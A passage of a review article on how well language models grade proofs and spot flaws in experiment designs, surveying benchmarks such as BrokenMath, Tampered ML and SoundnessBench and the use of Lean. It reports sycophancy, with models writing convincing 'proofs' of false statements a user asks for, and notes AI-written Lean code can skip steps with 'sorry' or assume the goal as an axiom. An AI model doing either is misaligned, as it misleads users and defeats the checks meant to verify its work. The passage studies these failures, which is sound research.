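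The inexpensive judges did about as well as the leading models. On a sample of 200 solutions, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' pass-or-fail grades 87.5% of the time and cost $0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 matched them 85.5% of the time and cost $32.45. The gap in agreement is too small to mean much, since GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. A judge that rejected every proof would have matched the experts 71.5% of the time.

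Naik and colleagues had found the small models up to about 10 percentage points behind. Grayzel's explanation is that a judge with a reference solution has less to work out itself. That makes his results less relevant to checking new research, which has no reference solution. It is also hard to choose a judge from a single test. Of the judges, Gemma-4-31B agreed least with the experts on IMO-GradingBench and most on ProofBench once he corrected for chance, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the reverse.

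On research mathematics, a judge's acceptance is even weaker evidence. For *LemmaBench*, expert mathematicians reviewed 44 model-written proofs of research lemmas, all of which a model judge had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83% of the proofs, depending on which model had written them. This is partly because the models succeeded on only about 7% to 12% of the lemmas, so most of the proofs the judge graded were flawed.

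### Proofs that leave nothing out

Some of these mistakes come from gaps and differences in standards, so it is useful to test models where neither is present. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a test with 300 proofs in propositional logic, which deals with combinations of statements such as "A or not B". Each proof is in a simple formal language that the prompt explains in full, and most have fewer than 50 lines. A program can check whether each proof is correct. The model has to do the same and, if a proof is wrong, identify the first error and its type.

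Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models, gave the right verdict on 97% of the proofs and was right about both the verdict and the error on 94%. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 51%, about the same as random guessing, and was right about both on 23%.

The strongest models were somewhat more likely to accept a flawed proof than to reject a correct one, though they made too few mistakes for a firm conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting correct proofs. Half of the 300 proofs were correct, but DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%.

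Even good models raised objections that a beginner in logic could answer. One rule allows a proof to go from "A or not B", together with B, to A. The rule requires one of the formulas B and "not B" to be the negation of the other, and the prompt explains that the order doesn't matter. GPT-5 called a correct use of this rule invalid, claiming that B is not the complement of "not B". GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake.

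Some false objections contained signs that they were wrong. In one case, GPT-4.1 marked a correct proof as wrong, then went back and forth in its description of the error and concluded that the proof was correct. DeepSeek-V3's explanations averaged 424 characters when it wrongly rejected a proof and 281 when it described a real error. For several models, this difference was large enough that a long explanation could serve as a simple warning sign. Stronger models such as Grok-4 wrongly rejected too few proofs to tell whether the same was true of them.

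### Asking for a proof of a false theorem

In all of these tests, the request indicates that the proof may be wrong. But a researcher who asks a model to prove a claim implies that the claim is true. If the claim is false, models often accept it anyway and write a convincing proof of it, a behavior known as sycophancy.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected more than 600 problems from competitions held in 2025 and had GPT-5 Mini use the solutions to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement. An IMO medallist then revised the statements and discarded those that were meaningless or obviously false, leaving 504.

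One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that certain polynomials have a nonreal root. The false version is to prove that they have none. Another problem is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. Its false version is to prove that the difference is 40, which is incorrect.

GPT-5, the best of the ten models, wrote a "proof" of the false statement in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst, did so in 70.2%. GPT-5 Mini classified the answers by a majority of three votes and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

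Models were usually more likely to "prove" a false version of a problem when they could not solve the original. Among problems that asked for a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. The rate was high even for problems GPT-5 could solve, so lack of ability is only part of the explanation.

Telling the tested models to check the statement first reduced the problem but did not remove it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, by 34.1 percentage points. The improvement came mainly from answers that proved the original, true theorem without saying that the user's version was false. A user who doesn't read such an answer closely could end up believing the false version.

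Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models prefer honest answers when they act as judges. Qwen3-235B wrote four answers to each problem and then compared them in pairs to choose the best. This lowered its rate of false proofs by only 8.6 points, far less than if it had picked an honest answer whenever there was one. The model often judged a false proof to be better than an answer that rejected the statement. When the model was instead asked how confident it was in each of 16 answers, choosing the least confident one lowered the rate by 6.4 points, and choosing the most confident one had almost no effect.

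Models were even less critical of statements presented as their own. The researchers asked a model to propose a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from the test, and then asked for a proof. This raised the rate of false proofs by up to 15.6 points. The set-up is artificial, but a system that proposes its own conjectures and then tries to prove them could have the same weakness.

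MathArena later ran a similar test on research mathematics. Its creators took statements from the abstracts of 87 recent papers and altered them so that they would be false if the paper was right, for example by reversing an implication. A model failed if it claimed to have a proof, and passed if it recognized that the statement was false or said that it could not prove it. A model could therefore pass every item by declining to answer.

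*Beyond Benchmarks* gives these results from spring 2026, with each model's score at writing olympiad proofs for comparison:

| Model | Score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad | False research statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |

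The strongest models of late 2026 are missing from this table and may do better. Among the models in it, those that were better at math produced fewer false proofs, but skill at olympiad problems doesn't explain the largest difference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 3 points apart on the olympiad, yet GPT-5.4 claimed to prove more than twice as many false statements. GPT-5.4 was also the most accurate of the three graders on that olympiad, so a model that grades other models' proofs well can still claim to prove a false statement when a user asks it to.

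## Checking proofs piece by piece and in formal language

To check a long proof in one reading, a model has to track every assumption and earlier result and detect when a later step misuses one, for example by relying on a condition from page 3 that no longer holds on page 20. Language models also tend to do worse at the same task as the input gets longer, an effect researchers call context rot. In the SPOT test, for example, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found more errors when they received only the page that contained the error.

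A model can avoid long inputs by checking a proof in short pieces. But a piece copied out of a proof usually lacks the assumptions it depends on, and nobody can tell whether it is valid without them. Someone first has to write them down, in prose or in a formal language such as Lean.

### Rewriting a proof as modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford first have a language model rewrite a proof as a set of modules. Each module contains premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose that connects them. A module can use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the reasoning isn't circular.

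The rewriting model must not repair the proof, because a repaired proof would pass even if the original was wrong. Another call to the model compares the rewrite with the original and sends the rewrite back if the meaning has changed. In the test on competition problems, the model got three attempts, and then the process continued even if differences remained.

The model then checks each module in a separate call. It receives the module and the statements of any results the module uses. It assumes those results are true, since other calls check them, but it has to confirm that the module meets their conditions.

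Next, a calibrating model compares all the objections with the original proof. It discards those that apply only to the rewrite or are too minor for the user's chosen strictness. It can also add errors that the module checks missed. The whole process runs *k* times, and the proof fails if any run finds an error.

For example, the method correctly rejected a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution showed that a certain set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The rewrite put the earlier result right next to the argument that misused it, so the model could compare them without rereading the whole solution.

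Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much text each check requires. Suppose that the text of every module has a length of at most *L* characters, and that a module inherits assumptions from at most *D* others. A module can use at most *L* other results, since mentioning each one takes at least one character. The checker therefore reads parts of at most *L* + *D* + 1 modules, or roughly

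*L*(*L* + *D* + 1)

characters, however many modules the proof has. This guarantees that the checks stay short, but not that the model gets them right.

### Three tests of the method

The first test used *Hard2Verify*, which contains 200 solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote for 80 competition problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions and judged 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake, even if it contained no new one.

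Models are better at rejecting these solutions than at locating the errors in them. In the original test, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% at judging whole solutions and 70.6% at identifying the first wrong step. Weaker models marked nearly every step as correct.

Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini check the same solutions both whole and split into modules. After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. A checker that finds the first mistake can easily mark the steps that depend on it, which makes the 90% less impressive.

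For the second test, they built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 mathematics papers whose authors admitted a total of 109 errors when posting corrected versions. The modular method found more of these errors and raised fewer other flags than a single reading of the paper, though both missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs. As on SPOT, precision was low partly because real errors outside the 109 counted as false positives.

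The scoring was also generous in that a flag counted as correct if it named the right theorem or lemma, even if it gave the wrong reason. In one of the papers, the proof of Lemma 5 overlooked one of the two equations that define a set, and the author no longer knows whether the main result is true. A checker could have earned credit for finding this error by objecting to anything in Lemma 5.

In the third test, FirstProofGradingBench, the model had to give the right reason for its verdict. The proofs come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute unpublished problems from their own research and referees review AI systems' answers. Barkallah and colleagues chose 16 proofs on which the referees agreed. Thirteen of these contained errors, 24 in total. The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and told it to look up definitions, check the conditions of every cited result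 and search for counterexamples.

In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for reading the whole proof. The difference in errors found is about three, so it could easily be smaller or larger on another set of proofs. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to estimate how often either method would reject a sound one.

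### What more runs and more pieces cost

Because one objection is enough to reject a proof, extra runs can only add flags. Suppose a proof has one error, and each run has a 50% chance of finding it and raises 0.2 false flags on average, all of them different. One run would have a precision of about 71%. Eight runs would almost certainly find the error but also raise 1.6 false flags on average, so precision would fall to about 38%.

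This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but real runs are not. On FirstProofGradingBench, extra runs raised the modular method's recall only from 66% to 71%, whereas independent runs would have reached 88% after two. All the runs in this test used the same rewrite to save money, so an error hidden by the rewrite would have been missed in every run. But the whole-proof method also gained almost nothing from repetition, which suggests that GPT-5.5 keeps missing the same errors.

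Dividing a proof into pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. The rewritten Hard2Verify solutions had about ten modules each. If every check had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a correct module, a correct solution would receive at least one objection 10% of the time in one run and 55% across eight runs. The calibrating model is meant to remove such objections. When Barkallah and colleagues accepted every objection instead, the method did worse than a plain reading of the whole solution.

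Barkallah and colleagues also had the model check the original steps one at a time, without rewriting them. The model could see the whole solution but judged only one step per call. It took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as a single call that judged the whole solution. The model did better when it checked the rewritten proof in one call than when it checked the original. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from stating the premises and conclusions clearly, not from splitting up the text. They expect this to help with arguments outside mathematics, but they tested only proofs.

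### Asking for the missing detail

A checker can also ask a model to write out the missing detail in a step instead of asking whether the step is wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a system that does this for every step. For each one, the model lists what it takes from the proof, what it takes from outside sources and what it treats as routine background. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source.

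A step passes if the model can complete the expansion without changing the original reasoning. It fails if the model identifies a false statement, an invalid inference or a misused theorem, and a second look confirms the problem. Otherwise the step stays open. If the model makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, the system rejects the whole proof.

Sun tested the system on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, of which experts had judged 10 invalid and 11 valid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a system also had to identify a step that was wrong. The table gives averages over three trials:

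| Method | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, strict prompt | 8 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's system | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Sun's system was the only one of the four methods to catch all ten invalid proofs. The three simpler methods all accepted one flawed proof that relied on false claims about an unfamiliar area of mathematics. But they caught most of the others, and reading one sentence at a time did as well overall as Sun's system. Ten proofs are too few to show that the system rarely misses errors, since a checker that misses 20% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

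Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects it had seen First Proof material in training. This is possible because the problems and expert comments are public, but the other models could have seen them too. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but this would miss runs where a model remembered the material without mentioning it.

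The system rejected three valid proofs because of conventions that the proofs didn't state. One proof assumed that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. Specialists take this for granted, although the general definition doesn't require it. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which are positive in practice but could be zero under the stated conditions. A reader outside the field might reasonably want these assumptions in writing.

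### Premises that nobody proved

Some proofs fail because of what they assume at the start. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, read the First Proof mathematicians' accounts of how AI systems had failed on the project's first ten problems. They sorted the failures into four kinds:

| Failure | Example from First Proof |
|---|---|
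| Invented citation | A proof in topology relied on lemmas that don't exist |
| Unproved premise | A proof called a false claim "a fundamental result" and built on it |
| Changed problem | A proof replaced the polynomials in the question with a related family |
| Steps that don't fit together | A proof smoothed a surface near each corner, but never checked that the results agreed where they overlapped |

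Checking each piece of a proof separately can't reveal that the proof solves a different problem from the one posed, because every piece may be correct. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a check that compares the theorem in the proof with the original question.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the problems. All eight failed, and each relied on at least one premise that the model had neither proved nor supported with a source. One problem was to determine whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that both assign probability zero to the same events. In one proof, the model asserted that the original measure was equivalent to a much simpler one. This is false in the three-dimensional case that the problem concerns, but the rest of the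 proof followed correctly from it.

These eight proofs don't show how common the problem is, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was far from the strongest model available and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose problems on which First Proof had already reported invented citations or unproved premises. The proofs do show why checking that cited works exist isn't enough. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found no citation that was definitely invented, and most of the cited works were real.

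They also built a tool to find unproved premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asks a model whether the sentence makes a nontrivial claim that the proof depends on but doesn't support. The tool flagged five such claims, all correctly by their own reading of the proofs. It flagged nothing in four of the eight proofs, where the model that wrote them had mostly applied a real result whose conditions didn't hold, without using any of the phrases. The test included no correct proofs, so it doesn't show how often the tool would flag a legitimate appeal to a well-known result.

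### What a formal proof settles

Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics, so no one has to judge whether a step is convincing. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs.

Formal proofs can save a reader a lot of work. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample that settled Alexander Grothendieck's 60-year-old question about group schemes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on a blog about Lean, describes how the blogger, a mathematician at Imperial College London, received the counterexample as a 12-page PDF, declined to read it and asked for a version in Lean. Four hours later, Anthropic's Claude Fable had translated it into 1,076 lines of code.

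The blogger then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the formal statement used only concepts from Mathlib (Lean's standard library of mathematics), that it stated that a counterexample exists, and that Lean accepted the proof. The blogger did not need to follow the argument itself.

Reading the statement is essential, because a formal proof may establish less than people expect. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence produced a formal version of another AI-generated counterexample, this one to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. It assumed a deep theorem in number theory, whose own proof takes more than 100 pages, and proved only that the counterexample follows from it. A month later, an OpenAI employee used Sol to produce a complete version without that assumption. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as many as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years.

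AI-generated Lean code also needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A model could use Lean's "sorry" keyword to skip part of a proof, or add the claim it was supposed to prove as an axiom. Lean has also had a soundness bug that could let it accept an invalid proof. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on that code by mid-November. Three of the papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

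### When the formal statement says something else

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the prose it was translated from. Experienced people make mistakes in this translation, as the AI audit of theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* showed. Browning and colleagues also cite FormalConjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems stated in Lean. By 2 October 2026, it had 3,604 statements, and contributors had made 511 corrections to statements that didn't express the intended problem. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several.

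Translation is difficult partly because mathematicians leave conventions unstated. Browning and colleagues found that a paper might refer to a "solution" of an equation without saying which of several definitions it meant. The translator then has to work out which one the author intended, and Lean will accept a valid proof that uses the wrong definition.

Models can help find these mismatches, but they often miss some. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 460 pairs of prose and Lean statements, along with the definitions and context needed to compare them. In one pair, a textbook theorem applied to vector spaces over the real or complex numbers, but the Lean version covered only the complex numbers. That version had appeared in an earlier benchmark as a correct translation.

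The models had to match each phrase with the corresponding code and say whether the two agreed. Feng and colleagues scored them with F1. If *P* is the precision and *R* the recall, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% at finding mismatches. A model would get about that score with precision and recall both at 47.8%, or with 80% precision and 34% recall. The scoring gave only partial credit for marking too much or too little text, so the models may have noticed some mismatches that they didn't mark precisely.

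GPT-6 Astra was much better at judging whether a pair had any mismatch, with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But it found every mismatch in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more. Someone who fixed only the mismatches it reported would often still have a faulty translation.

Feng and colleagues also removed the prose context from some pairs, which left 85 that nobody could judge without knowing what the author meant. GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% of them as undecidable. It usually assumed one meaning and gave a definite answer. When the researchers supplied the context for each possible meaning, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. This failure to detect ambiguity would also matter in an informal alignment argument, where a word such as "safe" may have several meanings and no textbook definition.

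A valid formal proof of a correct formal statement doesn't show that the original prose proof was right, because a model translating a flawed proof can change a step until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its prose proof. The formal proof still establishes the theorem it states.

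Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which rules out a perfect translator. The proof is little help in estimating how often a good model mistranslates an ordinary paper. The tests by Feng and colleagues are better evidence for that.

Much of mathematics is also still hard to state in Lean. Browning and colleagues considered 207 papers from the *Annals* and took ten months to translate the main theorems of 50. They rated 74 of the papers at their two highest levels of difficulty and translated none of those. Mathlib still lacked many basic definitions needed for fields such as symplectic geometry.

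### Using Lean to train a reader of prose

Lean can also help indirectly, by producing examples that teach a model to check ordinary proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each prose step with a matching step in Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so any mistakes were their own. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. Prose steps before the first failure counted as correct, and those from the failure onward counted as incorrect.

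A formal step can fail even if the prose proof is right, for instance if the model misused a Lean command. A second model tried to separate mathematical errors from formal ones. To see how well this worked, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disagreed with only one of the 52 labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

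They then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to come from the formal code. This helped but didn't solve the problem. For each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. No person checked its answers, so it may have missed some real errors. But these results suggest that a prose proof that passes in Lean is usually right, while a failure in Lean is weak evidence that the prose is wrong.

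The labels were still useful for training. A small model trained on them reached a balanced accuracy of 72.8% on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1% for the same model trained on an older set of human labels. Without this training, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5%. Both were below the 89.7% that GPT-5 had scored in the original test with a different prompt. Newer models may have improved little at this task, or some of the remaining disagreements may come from mistakes in the human labels.

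## Spotting flaws in machine-learning experiment designs

An experiment can be flawed before anyone runs it, for instance if the plan gives one method far more tuning than the method it is compared with. People who hope to automate part of alignment research need models that can spot such flaws in the plan. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this skill. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship program.

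### How the pairs are made

Each item in the test pairs an experiment design from a published paper with a nearly identical design that has a planted flaw. Ebadian and colleagues used 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences selected for talks or special attention between 2024 and 2026.

Claude Opus 4.6 first extracts the facts of one central experiment in a paper, such as its data, procedure, measurements and controls. It marks details missing from the paper as unspecified instead of guessing. The facts are then written up as a proposal in ordinary prose, typically about 1,050 words long. Several separate model calls vote on whether the proposal is faithful to the paper, and a proposal that fails twice is discarded.

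Opus 4.6 then plans a flaw and edits the proposal to introduce it. The typical edit changes 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Further checks remove a pair if the edited version matches another experiment in the paper, if a single experiment could satisfy both designs, if a reader would need the paper to see the flaw, or if odd wording reveals the flaw. Finally, Ebadian and colleagues dropped pairs that some models solved easily, which left 1,858 pairs.

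In one of the easier pairs, for example, the experiment compares two ways of classifying images. The first uses a neural network to predict a label directly from image features. The second detects a few concepts in the image and then uses a simple formula to predict the label from them. The tampered version limits the network to as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the formula has, supposedly to make the comparison fair.

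But the formula is only the last step of the second method. With 30 concepts and 10 labels, the formula needs about 300 parameters, while even the simplest direct link from 2,048 image features to 10 labels needs more than 20,000. The limit would severely weaken the network, so the second method would perform better whether or not concepts help.

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight types. About a fifth are confounded comparisons, which change something else along with the factor under study. Other designs give one method an unfair advantage, measure something other than what the claim is about, or remove the situation in which the method would be useful. In 7.8% of the pairs, the experiment relies on a theorem whose conditions no longer hold, and in 2.8% it uses information that should be unavailable, such as the test answers. The remaining types are degenerate comparisons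 and circular evaluations.

### Scores and the order of presentation

The model reads both designs twice, in reversed order the second time, and each time chooses the more methodologically sound one. It gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, so guessing would score 25%.

Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs it answered in both orders, but it declined to answer the others at least once. Counting those pairs as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested at different effort levels did better with more reasoning, though with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

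The test did not include several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had a large lead on MathErrataBench, and Claude Fable 5.1. It also does not cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the best current score could be higher.

Reversing the order of a pair often changed the verdict. Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. On 871 pairs, nearly half of the total, it chose the same position both times and so was right in only one order. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did this on about 14% of the pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first.

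A model that picks the sound design in only one of the two orders may just be lucky, since always choosing the first design would give the same result. To check this, Ebadian and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the tested model's reasoning in the successful order with a description of the planted flaw. In 92.0% of Opus 4.6's cases, the reasoning identified both the flaw and why it mattered, even though the model preferred the flawed design in the other order.

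Even when they were right in both orders, several models, especially the Claude Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original design came second. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how a model judges the original.

A user can detect the problem by asking twice, with the order of the pair swapped the second time. Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders for about half of the pairs, and those verdicts were right about 81% of the time. The user would need another way to judge the remaining pairs.

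### What misled the models

Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning in cases where models chose the tampered design. The reasoning often identified the relevant issue but then gave a reason to discount it.

The models sometimes treated detail as rigor. In one tampered design, the image captions leaked information the method was not supposed to have. A model acknowledged the leak but called it "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure," even though disclosing the leak did not fix the experiment.

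Models also treated common practice as proof of validity, though a common approach can be wrong for a particular question. One model preferred a tampered design because it followed the usual approach in visual reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from images. In other cases, models repeated the justification given in the tampered text. The image-classification example includes such a justification, presenting the crippling limit as a way to ensure fairness.

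Some models relied on false memories. One claimed to recall the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the tampered design because it matched the misquotation.

Other mistakes were errors in reasoning. A model might list problems with both designs without recognizing which problem was decisive, or apply a sound principle in the wrong direction. Models also argued opposite sides of the same question. One tampered design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this exclusion a warning sign when the original design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the original came second.

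These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs. But an experiment by Ebadian and colleagues supports the idea that models often give a flaw too little weight. The researchers gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro different kinds of hints on 896 pairs that at least one of three strong models had failed.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when told that one design contained a deliberate flaw, and improved further when told its type. They also did better with separate reviews of each design that ranked the problems by severity, even without being told that anyone had tampered with a design. Opus 4.7 did best with all of this help combined, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing more once it had been told the type of flaw.

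Some of the improvement may be luck. Ebadian and colleagues chose these pairs partly because the two models had failed on them, so a second attempt would probably have gone better anyway. In practice, users wouldn't know in advance which type of flaw to tell a model to look for. They could ask about each of the eight types in turn, but that would probably produce more false alarms.

### How far to trust the answer key

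The original design counts as the right answer even if it is imperfect, as long as the tampered design is worse. To check that it was, 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. Reviewers first chose the design they thought was sounder, without knowing which one had been tampered with. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious.

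Reviewers accepted 166 of the 210 flaws. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong models had failed. After adjusting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all the pairs are valid, plus or minus about five percentage points. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the method but considered the new version a reasonable alternative.

The true figure could be lower. Before they saw the answer, the reviewers chose the original in only 59% of the pairs, even though the page highlighted every difference. Of the 73 who had chosen the tampered design, 46 agreed that the flaw was real after reading the explanation. Some had probably missed a real problem, but others may have agreed because the explanation sounded confident.

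Invalid pairs make the models look worse than they are. If 14% of the pairs have no right answer, a judge that guessed on those and got all the others right would score about 90%, so Opus 5's 77.9% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. Invalid pairs are also more common among the pairs that models fail. Reviewers accepted 66% of the flaws that all three of the strongest models in the comparison had missed, and 93% of those that at least two had caught.

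Removing the easy pairs also lowered the scores, so the same models would do better on a random set of tampered experiments. However, the format helps the models a lot, because they can compare two designs that differ by 20 words to see where to look. A real proposal comes without a sound version to compare it with, may have several flaws or none, and may involve choices that researchers can settle only by running the experiment both ways.

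### One design at a time

Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100, using 1,000 of the pairs. A model succeeded if the original's average score over three attempts was higher than the tampered version's, so guessing would be right half the time. Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%. Every model's success rate was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it compared the same designs directly, with each presentation order counted separately.

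Even 68.8% overstates how well Opus 5 would screen proposals. Scoring the original 86 and the tampered version 85 would count as a success, although both scores fall in the scoring guide's range for a sound design, 70 to 89. Across pairs, success at comparing two designs was also only weakly correlated with success at scoring them separately (0.17 to 0.26, depending on the model).

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' verdicts on individual proposals with no planted flaws. To create the proposals, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, but not the results, from each of 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR. A proposal counted as weak if ICLR reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of 2 or less out of 4, and as sound if the average was at least 3. The study used an ordinary prompt that asked for a structured assessment and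 a strict one that told the model to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

| Model and prompt | Weak proposals rejected (recall) | Sound proposals rejected (false-positive rate) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% | 58.9% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 64.6% | 25.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
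| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 28.2% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 69.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, models approved nearly three-quarters of the weak proposals on average. The strict prompt made them reject far more proposals of both kinds, but average balanced accuracy barely changed, because it rose for half of the models and fell for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, while GPT-5.4, the best model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one.

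The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some down for problems that weren't visible in the plans. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound.

### Proposals for AI safety research

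A sound experiment may still not be worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

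Other researchers' estimated accuracy on these pairs is 77%. Fable 5 reached 60%, and the other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Opus 5, which had done well on *Tampered ML*. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability, although the best of 19 models could reach 60% on such a small test partly by luck.

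The answer key is much less certain than one based on planted flaws. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues used scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after the discussions.

The order of the proposals mattered here too. Reversing it changed the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities shifted most tended to score worst, even though their final scores averaged both orders.

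The models also overrated proposals that directly answered the question in the prompt. Baig and colleagues had generated every proposal from such a question but told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. When two proposals came from the same question, the question still seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

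## Judging critiques and counterexamples in philosophy and alignment

The answer key for *TASTE* was uncertain because experts disagreed. In philosophy, nobody can look up the right conclusion, but people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Cooper and colleagues used this to build a test of whether language models can judge philosophical arguments.

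### Scoring an argument without knowing the right conclusion

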